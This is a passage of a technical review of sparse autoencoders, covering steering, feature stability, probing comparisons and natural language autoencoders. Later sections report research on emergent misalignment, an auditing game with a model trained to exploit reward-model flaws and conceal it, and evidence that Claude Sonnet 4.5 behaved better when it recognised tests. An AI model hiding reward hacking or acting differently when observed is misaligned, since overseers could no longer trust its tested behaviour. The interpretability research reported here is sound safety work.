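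Pushing a model's activations along a latent's direction by different amounts gives a dose curve, which can show that the latent's label is misleading. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that fires most strongly when the model denies having thoughts or feelings. They asked the model about its nature while pushing its activations this way. The activation vectors at the latent's layer have an average length of about 1,600.

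| Push | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Pushing the latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer" to +500 made the model write like a contemplative philosopher, rather than add disclaimers as the label suggests, although only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. A latent in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner example. At −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, the model switched to speaking as "we" in every answer, and the text stayed as varied as before. A screen of 50 Qwen latents found no other coherent switch, but this doesn't show that such cases are rare, because Qwen's text broke down before the pushes were strong enough to change its style.

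Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three Qwen latents at once. Some of the model's answers, even to a request for a soup recipe, kept their normal form but had meaningless codes in place of content. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations equally. Five other triples of active latents, matched for the size of the intervention, never produced it in 360 answers. However, they caused more word loops and similar breakdowns than the original three, which therefore stood out for the kind of damage they caused rather than the amount.

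Ablating a latent may change a model's behavior only because the latent is often active. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) controls for this when measuring how often a model corrects itself after steering pushes it off course. Ablating 26 latents associated with self-correction reduced the self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random latents with similar activation frequency and strength gave a rate of 4.2%, not significantly different from the original. The effect seems specific to the chosen latents, though it is only one percentage point.

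### Effects on unrelated outputs

An intervention can have the intended effect and still disturb unrelated answers, as the bridge model's advice on spending $10 shows. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strengthened their three latents, philosophical vocabulary appeared in 32 of 36 answers about soup, car engines and flat tyres. Strengthening just one of them, with a similar overall distortion, had the same effect in 25 of 45 answers. We can only see this spread if the test includes unrelated tasks.

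*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) applies a stricter control for spread to steering directions computed from contrasting prompts rather than from a dictionary. It scales random directions until they disrupt unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does. The real directions shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the shift stayed near zero for these controls, for random directions of equal length, and for directions computed from shuffled labels. Researchers could apply the same test to autoencoder latents.

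### What the error may carry

Keeping the reconstruction error makes an ablation fair, but it also makes a null result harder to interpret. If the error contains the same information as the latent, removing the latent may change nothing even though the model uses the concept.

The error is partly systematic. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the activation vector can predict about half of the error vector, and that larger autoencoders mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. The autoencoder itself may introduce part of the unpredictable half. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed an earlier finding that replacing x with its reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance. The gap generally narrowed when the random points followed the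 natural spread of activations, though the amount depended on the layer. Marks and colleagues treat the errors as nodes, which at least measures how much of a behaviour passes through them.

Even a precise edit doesn't show that training found the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries in which the encoder or decoder directions stayed at or close to their random starting values. On a test of targeted edits, these dictionaries scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. With 73,728 latents to choose from for Gemma 2 2B, a researcher might find a few that work for a given edit even if training has barely moved their directions.

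## Whether the learned features are stable and belong to the model

Another way to check a dictionary is to train again under changed conditions and see whether the same latents come back.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its features can be broken down into simpler ones). If a sparse autoencoder had found that set, a second run from another random seed would produce the same latents. A larger dictionary would keep the latents of a smaller one and add more. Different training text would change only which of the rarer features appeared. The method should also not produce latents that look just as good when applied to a network that has learned nothing.

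### Hedging, splitting and absorption

Even if a model has a neat set of features, training can mix them up. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) considers a model with features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Their directions are perpendicular, and half the pets in the data are dogs and half are cats. The model then represents a dog as (1, 1, 0) and a cat as (1, 0, 1).

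If the dictionary has only one latent here, the pure pet direction (1, 0, 0) leaves a squared error of 1 on each vector. The direction (0.82, 0.41, 0.41) leaves only 0.5, so training will favour it. This latent fires on all pets, but its direction includes part of the dog and cat directions, so amplifying it in a text about dogs would also add some cat. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging and describe it as a problem of narrow dictionaries and correlated features.

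With two latents, the dictionary can use (0.71, 0.71, 0) for dogs and (0.71, 0, 0.71) for cats. Each reconstructs its vector perfectly, but no latent now fires on every pet, which is called splitting. Three latents could represent pet, dog and cat separately, but every vector would need two active latents instead of one. Under a strict sparsity limit, training can therefore favor the split version however large the dictionary is.

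In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some tokens it should detect. If "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "snake" has (0, 1), the token "snake" gives (1, 1). Two latents with these directions would each have an activation of 1, for an L1 penalty proportional to 2. A snake latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the vector alone with an activation of 1.41. Training therefore lowers the penalty by silencing the "starts with S" latent on "snake", while it still fires on "sun" and "seven". Encoder weights of (1, −1) would do this, since they give 1 for "sun" and 0 for "snake". Someone who saw only the texts that activate the latent would mistake it for a reliable detector of words that start with S.

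A token's first letter is convenient for measuring absorption because it is always known. Li and Ren (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Time-Aware Feature Selection*. Researchers train a linear probe to recognise the letter and find the latents that recognise it best. They then look for tokens that the probe gets right but these latents miss. A token counts as absorbed if some other latent points partly along the probe's direction and contributes at least 40% of the probe's output. *A is for Absorption* (2024) applied a measure of this kind to Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries and found more absorption in wider and sparser ones.

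### Training again from another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

Since the order of latents is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that matches latents one-to-one between the two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. The cosine similarity between unrelated directions in 768 dimensions seldom exceeds 0.1, so such matches don't arise by chance.

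Paulo and Belrose found that two training runs of a sparse autoencoder shared only 42% of their latents. When they trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. For autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30%.

The unshared latents had lower detection scores on average, but some were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87, although its partner in the other run was almost unrelated to it. Any single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

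The overlap also depends on the settings. It fell when the dictionary had more latents or more of them were active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU and Gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. These differences may partly explain why earlier studies, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2, found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose also learned from the Google DeepMind team that every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similarity between those dictionaries is weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

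In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a latent similar to a given one reappears in an independent run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Using artificial data, they showed that runs can agree on the small subspace that a feature occupies but divide it into different latents, just as two runs can divide a circle representing the days of the week at different points. An unstable latent may therefore represent an arbitrary part of a real feature.

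These problems can all occur even when the reconstruction score is good. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 model. They added latents one at a time from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the new latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked, but if it rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

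Latents in the larger dictionary tended to lower the error if their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. When Leask and colleagues compared the two smallest dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one were below this threshold. One of them fires on "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The same thing happened at each doubling they examined, up to 12,288 latents, so it was not limited to the smallest dictionary, whose 768 latents are unsurprisingly too few for a stream of 768 dimensions.

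Larger dictionaries can be more complete, but their latents also seem to be less atomic. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The second dictionary is sparser but has no latent for blue in general.

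To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein from directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

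The parts are clearly related to the latents they make up, but the meta-SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The Einstein latent could therefore have a component that no combination of the features for scientists and Germans captures. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task.

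### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced each weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else. A third was the model before any training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

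Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the stream had dimensions, with 32 active per token. The researchers scored 100 latents per dictionary by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell their one-layer model apart from a random one.

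Latents from a randomised network may score well on interpretability because the network still gives a token such as "river" much the same vector each time. A latent can pick out that token, and "the word 'river'" is then an accurate description of the latent. Heap and colleagues checked how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, but in randomised models the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The two kinds of network therefore yield different latents, but the interpretability score doesn't reflect the difference.

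A latent that fires on a single word may therefore reflect nothing the model learned. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is stronger evidence of learning, because nothing in a random network would give similar vectors to a Russian sentence about the bridge and a photograph of it.

### Synthetic data with known features

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each vector from about 20 of them. The autoencoders had the advantage of settings that matched the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active per vector.

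A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with its true direction. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders did about as badly as BatchTopK, although these three each explained roughly 67% of the variance.

The researchers then made some features far more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Explained variance therefore didn't reflect how many features each design recovered.

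This test is hard in one respect, because the active features interfere with one another. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, so 19 other active features disturb the reading of any one feature by about 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.26 for 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. But TopK's near-perfect score in the first setting shows that the features could be recovered despite this interference. TopK also came closest to the true directions in another set of artificial data, where features were correlated.

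### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested three kinds of deliberately restricted autoencoders on targeted edits. The first had a decoder with directions frozen at random values, and the second had a frozen random encoder. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

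In the main comparison, the autoencoders with restricted training scored 0.87 for interpretability and the fully trained ones 0.90. Sparse probing picks the one latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from other texts. On this test, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. The test of targeted edits uses a learned mask to select which latents to swap between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", so that the model changes the country it gives but not the language.

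The headline scores come from different handicapped versions. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

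No handicapped version matches full training on every test. The frozen decoder does well at probing and badly at edits, and the soft-frozen one does the reverse. The researchers drew the frozen decoder's directions to match the covariance of real activations, so those directions were not pure noise. Across the models and layers tested, full training was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and edits, and in all 30 on explained variance. Still, the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if these tests measured whether training had found the right directions.

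Training can still turn a soft-frozen latent toward a true feature, so its final direction isn't purely random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u can be any direction perpendicular to r and is learned in training. If u is a true feature, the latent's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in this space. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting point has practically no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature, but a latent can carry a good deal of the feature without being that close to it.

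The soft-frozen version also trains its encoder without constraints, and the encoder determines when a latent fires. The encoder can learn to detect a concept precisely even if the decoder direction is poor, so a high interpretability score for this version isn't so surprising. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the BatchTopK latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

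Tightening the limit to a cosine of 0.95 restricts the learned component to at most 0.31. This reduced explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68. Most of the performance on probing and editing therefore doesn't depend on the decoder directions having moved far.

Korznikov and colleagues also tracked an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder during training. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to where they started. This may partly explain why the learned features depend on the seed. Suppose two runs learn the same component u, but each run's latent is 0.6u plus 0.8 times its own unrelated starting direction. The two latents then have a cosine of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and Paulo and Belrose's test would count them as different.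 Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increases the overlap between runs, which fits this explanation.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that this variation is compatible with a single true set of features. They postulate a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of feature directions, and at most K of the model's M features are active on any input. They also require the directions to differ enough that two different sparse combinations never give the same vector.

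From this they prove a uniqueness theorem. Any other dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly needs at least K active features, and one with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K for some inputs. A dictionary that reproduces every vector with the same M and K as the original must be the same dictionary. If the original has 3,200 features with 20 active at once, a dictionary with 3,199 entries would need at least 40 active features for some inputs.

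The theorem assumes that the inputs are rich, meaning that features occur in every combination and their strengths vary freely. The blue square example doesn't meet this assumption, because one latent can stand for both blue and square only if they always occur at equal strength. If blue can be strong while square is weak, a single direction can't represent every case, and the nine-latent dictionary no longer works. So whether larger dictionaries should settle on atomic features depends partly on how independently the strengths vary in a real model, which the theorem doesn't address.

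Real dictionaries are also too small to hold every feature, and only approximate. For these, Peng and colleagues prove the "recovery principle". A dictionary with nearly the lowest possible error and the right number of active latents recovers the most common features, and a larger one recovers more of them. A feature is certain to appear if it is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit. This guarantee is weak, because if frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of features it is sure to contain. In simulations, autoencoders did much better than the guarantee.

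They tested the theory on two text embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Such a model turns a whole passage into one vector, mainly for use in search. The researchers trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors and matched decoder directions at a cosine of 0.7. At size 4,096, about 70% of the latents had a match in every one of the five larger dictionaries. For the Gemini model they also trained some sizes from a second seed:

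| Dictionary size | Matched in a run from another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

Next they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched across collections. Directions from principal component analysis matched less often, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%, so similar data alone doesn't explain the agreement.

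The theory also predicts that general latents lost to splitting should return in larger dictionaries. In each dictionary, Peng and colleagues took the latent that best identified words starting with "a" and measured how often it fired on words starting with "ab". It fired on 96% of them at a dictionary size of 512, 24% at 2,048, and 95% at 131,072. However, the dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest. Too strict a sparsity limit may therefore be the main cause of splitting, as in the pet example. The higher absorption in sparser Gemma Scope dictionaries also supports this.

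### How far the findings conflict

The papers' measurements conflict less than their titles do. At 32,768 latents, Peng and colleagues found that 54% of latents recur with another seed. Paulo and Belrose found 42% in a different kind of model, using a stricter rule that also required the encoder directions to match. Both found that the share falls as dictionaries grow, which Paulo and Belrose take to mean that autoencoders diverge with scale. But the number of reproducible latents in the Gemini dictionaries rose fivefold, from 3,564 at size 4,096 to 17,856 at size 32,768, while the number of unstable latents also rose greatly.

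Studies also broadly agree that common features are recovered more reliably than rare ones. In the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, the designs recovered the most frequent features and missed the rarer ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents were mostly rare. In the three largest Gemini dictionaries that Peng and colleagues could test, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% of the time. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the latents that fired most often recurred in every run and the rarest recurred in none, but between these extremes many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones.

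The disagreement is about the unstable latents. According to the atomic theory, they are mixtures that will separate into true features given more latents and a better sparsity setting. Leask and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose, think there may be no correct way to divide them. Neither side has settled this. Even with 131,072 latents, nobody knows how many features remain to be found, and defenders of the theory can always attribute an unstable latent to a dictionary that is still too small.

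One of the main objections, that latents stay near their random starting points, doesn't apply to most of the stable latents. Two latents that had stayed near unrelated starting points would seldom reach a cosine similarity of 0.7, so most of those that recur must have moved a long way towards a common direction. The results on random transformers are harder to answer. Single-word latents reflect the text, so they would probably recur across seeds in an untrained network too, and Peng and colleagues didn't run that control. They also didn't test residual streams, the source of most dictionaries in use.

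A researcher whose claim rests on one latent can at least train a second dictionary from another seed and look for the same latent there. This takes about 12 hours on one graphics processor at the scale Korznikov and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B.

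## How sparse autoencoders compare with simpler methods in practice

An unstable dictionary could still be worth training if it did some job better than the alternatives. To detect a known property, a researcher can train a linear probe on labelled examples. To change a model's behaviour, they can write a prompt, fine-tune the model, or steer it along the difference between its average activations on two sets of texts. To find patterns nobody anticipated, they can read the data, cluster it, or ask a language model what stands out.

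### Detecting a known property

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on the front page. The probes used the activation vector of the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The sparse autoencoder probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activation vector and four other standard classifiers.

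They expected latents to help most when the training data were poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful variables is less likely to fit accidental patterns. To test this, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. For eight tasks, they also tested the probes on a different kind of text from the training text.

If researchers try many probes and report whichever does best on the test, some sparse probe will win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by using separate validation data to choose the best method for each task before running the test. With plentiful data, this procedure chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including sparse probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. With scarce or unbalanced data, including them made no meaningful difference. Validation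 data are unreliable when labels are wrong or the text changes, so in those cases the researchers compared a sparse probe directly with logistic regression, and the sparse probe did worse on average.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, with French translations as the unfamiliar text. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English, meaning it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 99% of the time. In French its AUC was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would fail in French. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet did work across languages, so researchers have to check each latent separately.

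Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for sparse probes that take each latent's highest activation in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which sparse probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline that could also learn which tokens to use. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "were initially tricked by promising results" several times, until they found a stronger baseline.

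In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task that matters for safety. They trained probes on harmful requests from one collection and harmless instructions from another. They put some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only for a word count of the text. The final test used other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent framings that were absent from training.

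The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

On familiar prompts, a probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions had an AUC only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts the gap was 0.048. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that the probe needed to generalise, and choosing latents more cleverly would not recover it. Smith and colleagues also consider the possibility that harmful intent is not a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do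 badly.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the dictionary, because the team had used it to clean the data. One of the best latents for separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before training either kind of probe, so the linear probe also benefited from the dictionary.

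Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritise fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, based on their own result and other negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They still hoped to use the method to explore mysterious failures, but guessed that the field had invested too much in it. For someone who has labels and wants a detector, the evidence clearly favours the linear probe, which also needs much less compute. Korznikov and colleagues got nearly the same probing scores from partly random dictionaries, so even the modest success of single latents is weak evidence of what training adds.

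### Changing behaviour

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on detection and steering in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write 144 training examples for each. In the steering test, Gemma 2 had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0.

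These are averages over two layers in each of two models:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
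| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Using the training examples to choose latents raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the shortfall therefore came from bad labels rather than missing latents, but a classifier that only counted words still scored 0.914. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

The linear probe was excellent at detection but worse than the latents at steering. *StefanHex's Shortform* explains why the best directions for the two jobs differ. Suppose truth has the direction t = (1, 0) and an unrelated feature has the direction f = (0.6, 0.8). The best probe for truth should ignore f, so it uses the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). This direction equals 1.25t − 0.75f, so adding it to an activation would strengthen truth but also remove some of the unrelated feature. The difference between the mean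 activations on true and false texts gives t itself, as long as the unrelated feature is equally strong on average in both.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench used the wrong latents. Some latents mainly detect a pattern in the input, while others mainly promote certain output tokens, and few do both. One early-layer latent fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it eventually made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a later-layer latent that promotes "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

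To find latents of the second kind, they amplify each one on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much this promotes the tokens its decoder direction points towards. Keeping only high-scoring latents raised the AxBench result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the scores Wu and colleagues had published, 0.191 and 0.140. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, steering already scored higher than those baselines before any selection. The filter also drops concepts whose latents steer badly, whereas the scores for prompting and fine-tuning cover all the concepts.

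Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. They matched each tag to latents that fired often on posts with that tag and seldom on others, then kept the 50 best matches for each forum. With labels from several of the forums, steering did about as well as LoRA but not as well as prompting. Removing the output test they borrowed from Arad and colleagues made little difference, so good labels seem to have mattered more.

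This shows that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but not that it contains one for every concept an engineer might want to steer. Matching latents to concepts also requires labelled data, which dictionaries were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering "controlled damage" and think it more useful for research than for products. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering it.

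Steering may be more useful where prompting fails. Merchant and Levy also steered Gemma 3 27B with their five candidate latents for forecasting. Even when told not to use later information, the model tended to name companies that were taken over afterwards. Amplifying a latent labelled "by and before" substantially reduced this, while general test scores stayed above 90% of their normal level. None of the other four latents worked. Merchant and Levy compared the result only with the unsteered model, so fine-tuning or steering with a difference of means might have worked as well.

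### Finding what nobody looked for

Peng, Movva and other researchers argued in 2025 that these negative results come from tasks involving known concepts, and that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown ones. People can only label examples of a concept they have already thought of, but a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of candidate concepts without labels.

Some of the same researchers had already tested sparse autoencoders as a tool for discovering patterns in collections of text, such as what makes people click on a headline. They trained a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model name them. This method found about twice as many statistically significant patterns as rival methods, including some that asked a language model to propose hypotheses, and it needed far less computation. This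 is a proper comparison of methods for discovering patterns, though the patterns were in the texts rather than in how a model works.

Dictionaries can also reveal faults in data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences but often did not match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. A vote among three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation separated AI-written from human text because the AI text more often ended in a full stop. They could also find both problems with logistic regression, in the second case by running the classifier over ordinary text and looking at what activated it most. The dictionary was more convenient because its latents already had labels and examples.

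Clustering is another way to search for concepts without labels. In a weekend experiment, StefanHex replaced each activation vector with the centre of its nearest cluster. This captured 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders but less than better ones. Similar reconstruction doesn't mean the two methods would find the same concepts, because clustering assigns each vector to one cluster, while a sparse autoencoder can break it into several parts.

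In 2025, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a latent in GPT-4o that helps control emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. They ran the same prompts through the model before and after this fine-tuning, ranked the latents by how much their activations had grown, and steered the model with the top candidates. The latent with the strongest effect activates on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Amplifying it made the original model give harmful answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

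Other researchers suppressed emergent misalignment in an open Qwen model without a sparse autoencoder, using a difference of means. The sparse autoencoder added the explanation that fine-tuning had strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned from its training text. In some cases, even this explanation had a simpler source, because references to taking on a "bad boy persona" appeared in the step-by-step reasoning of some of OpenAI's reasoning models.

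Anthropic tested discovery more directly in a 2025 auditing game. It trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing itself. The fourth team failed, but it could only chat with the model.

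Later that year, Anthropic used dictionaries in its pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the latents whose activation on alignment tests had grown most during training responded to fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed such latents, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised them as tests. Sonnet 4.5's answers already showed that it often suspected a test, but suppressing the latents let the researchers check whether this affected its behaviour.

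### Natural Language Autoencoders

A dictionary can only describe an activation as a combination of its own latents, and someone still has to interpret each latent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that replaces the list of latents with ordinary text.

A Natural Language Autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original vector from this text alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, the training loss is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction.

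The untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never seen a middle-layer vector in place of a token. The researchers therefore first train both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gives an explained variance of about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor is trained on those descriptions. This raises explained variance to 0.6–0.8. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the descriptions also become more informative during this stage, although the reward depends on reconstruction.

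The two models could in theory develop a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions match something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet to complete, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the second, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the description to match. They then converted both versions into vectors and steered the model along the difference. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended.

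The main weakness is that the descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentions. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than specific details, and statements that recur over several neighbouring tokens are also more reliable. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but not claims about what the model is thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that even an implausible description might be true of the underlying computation.

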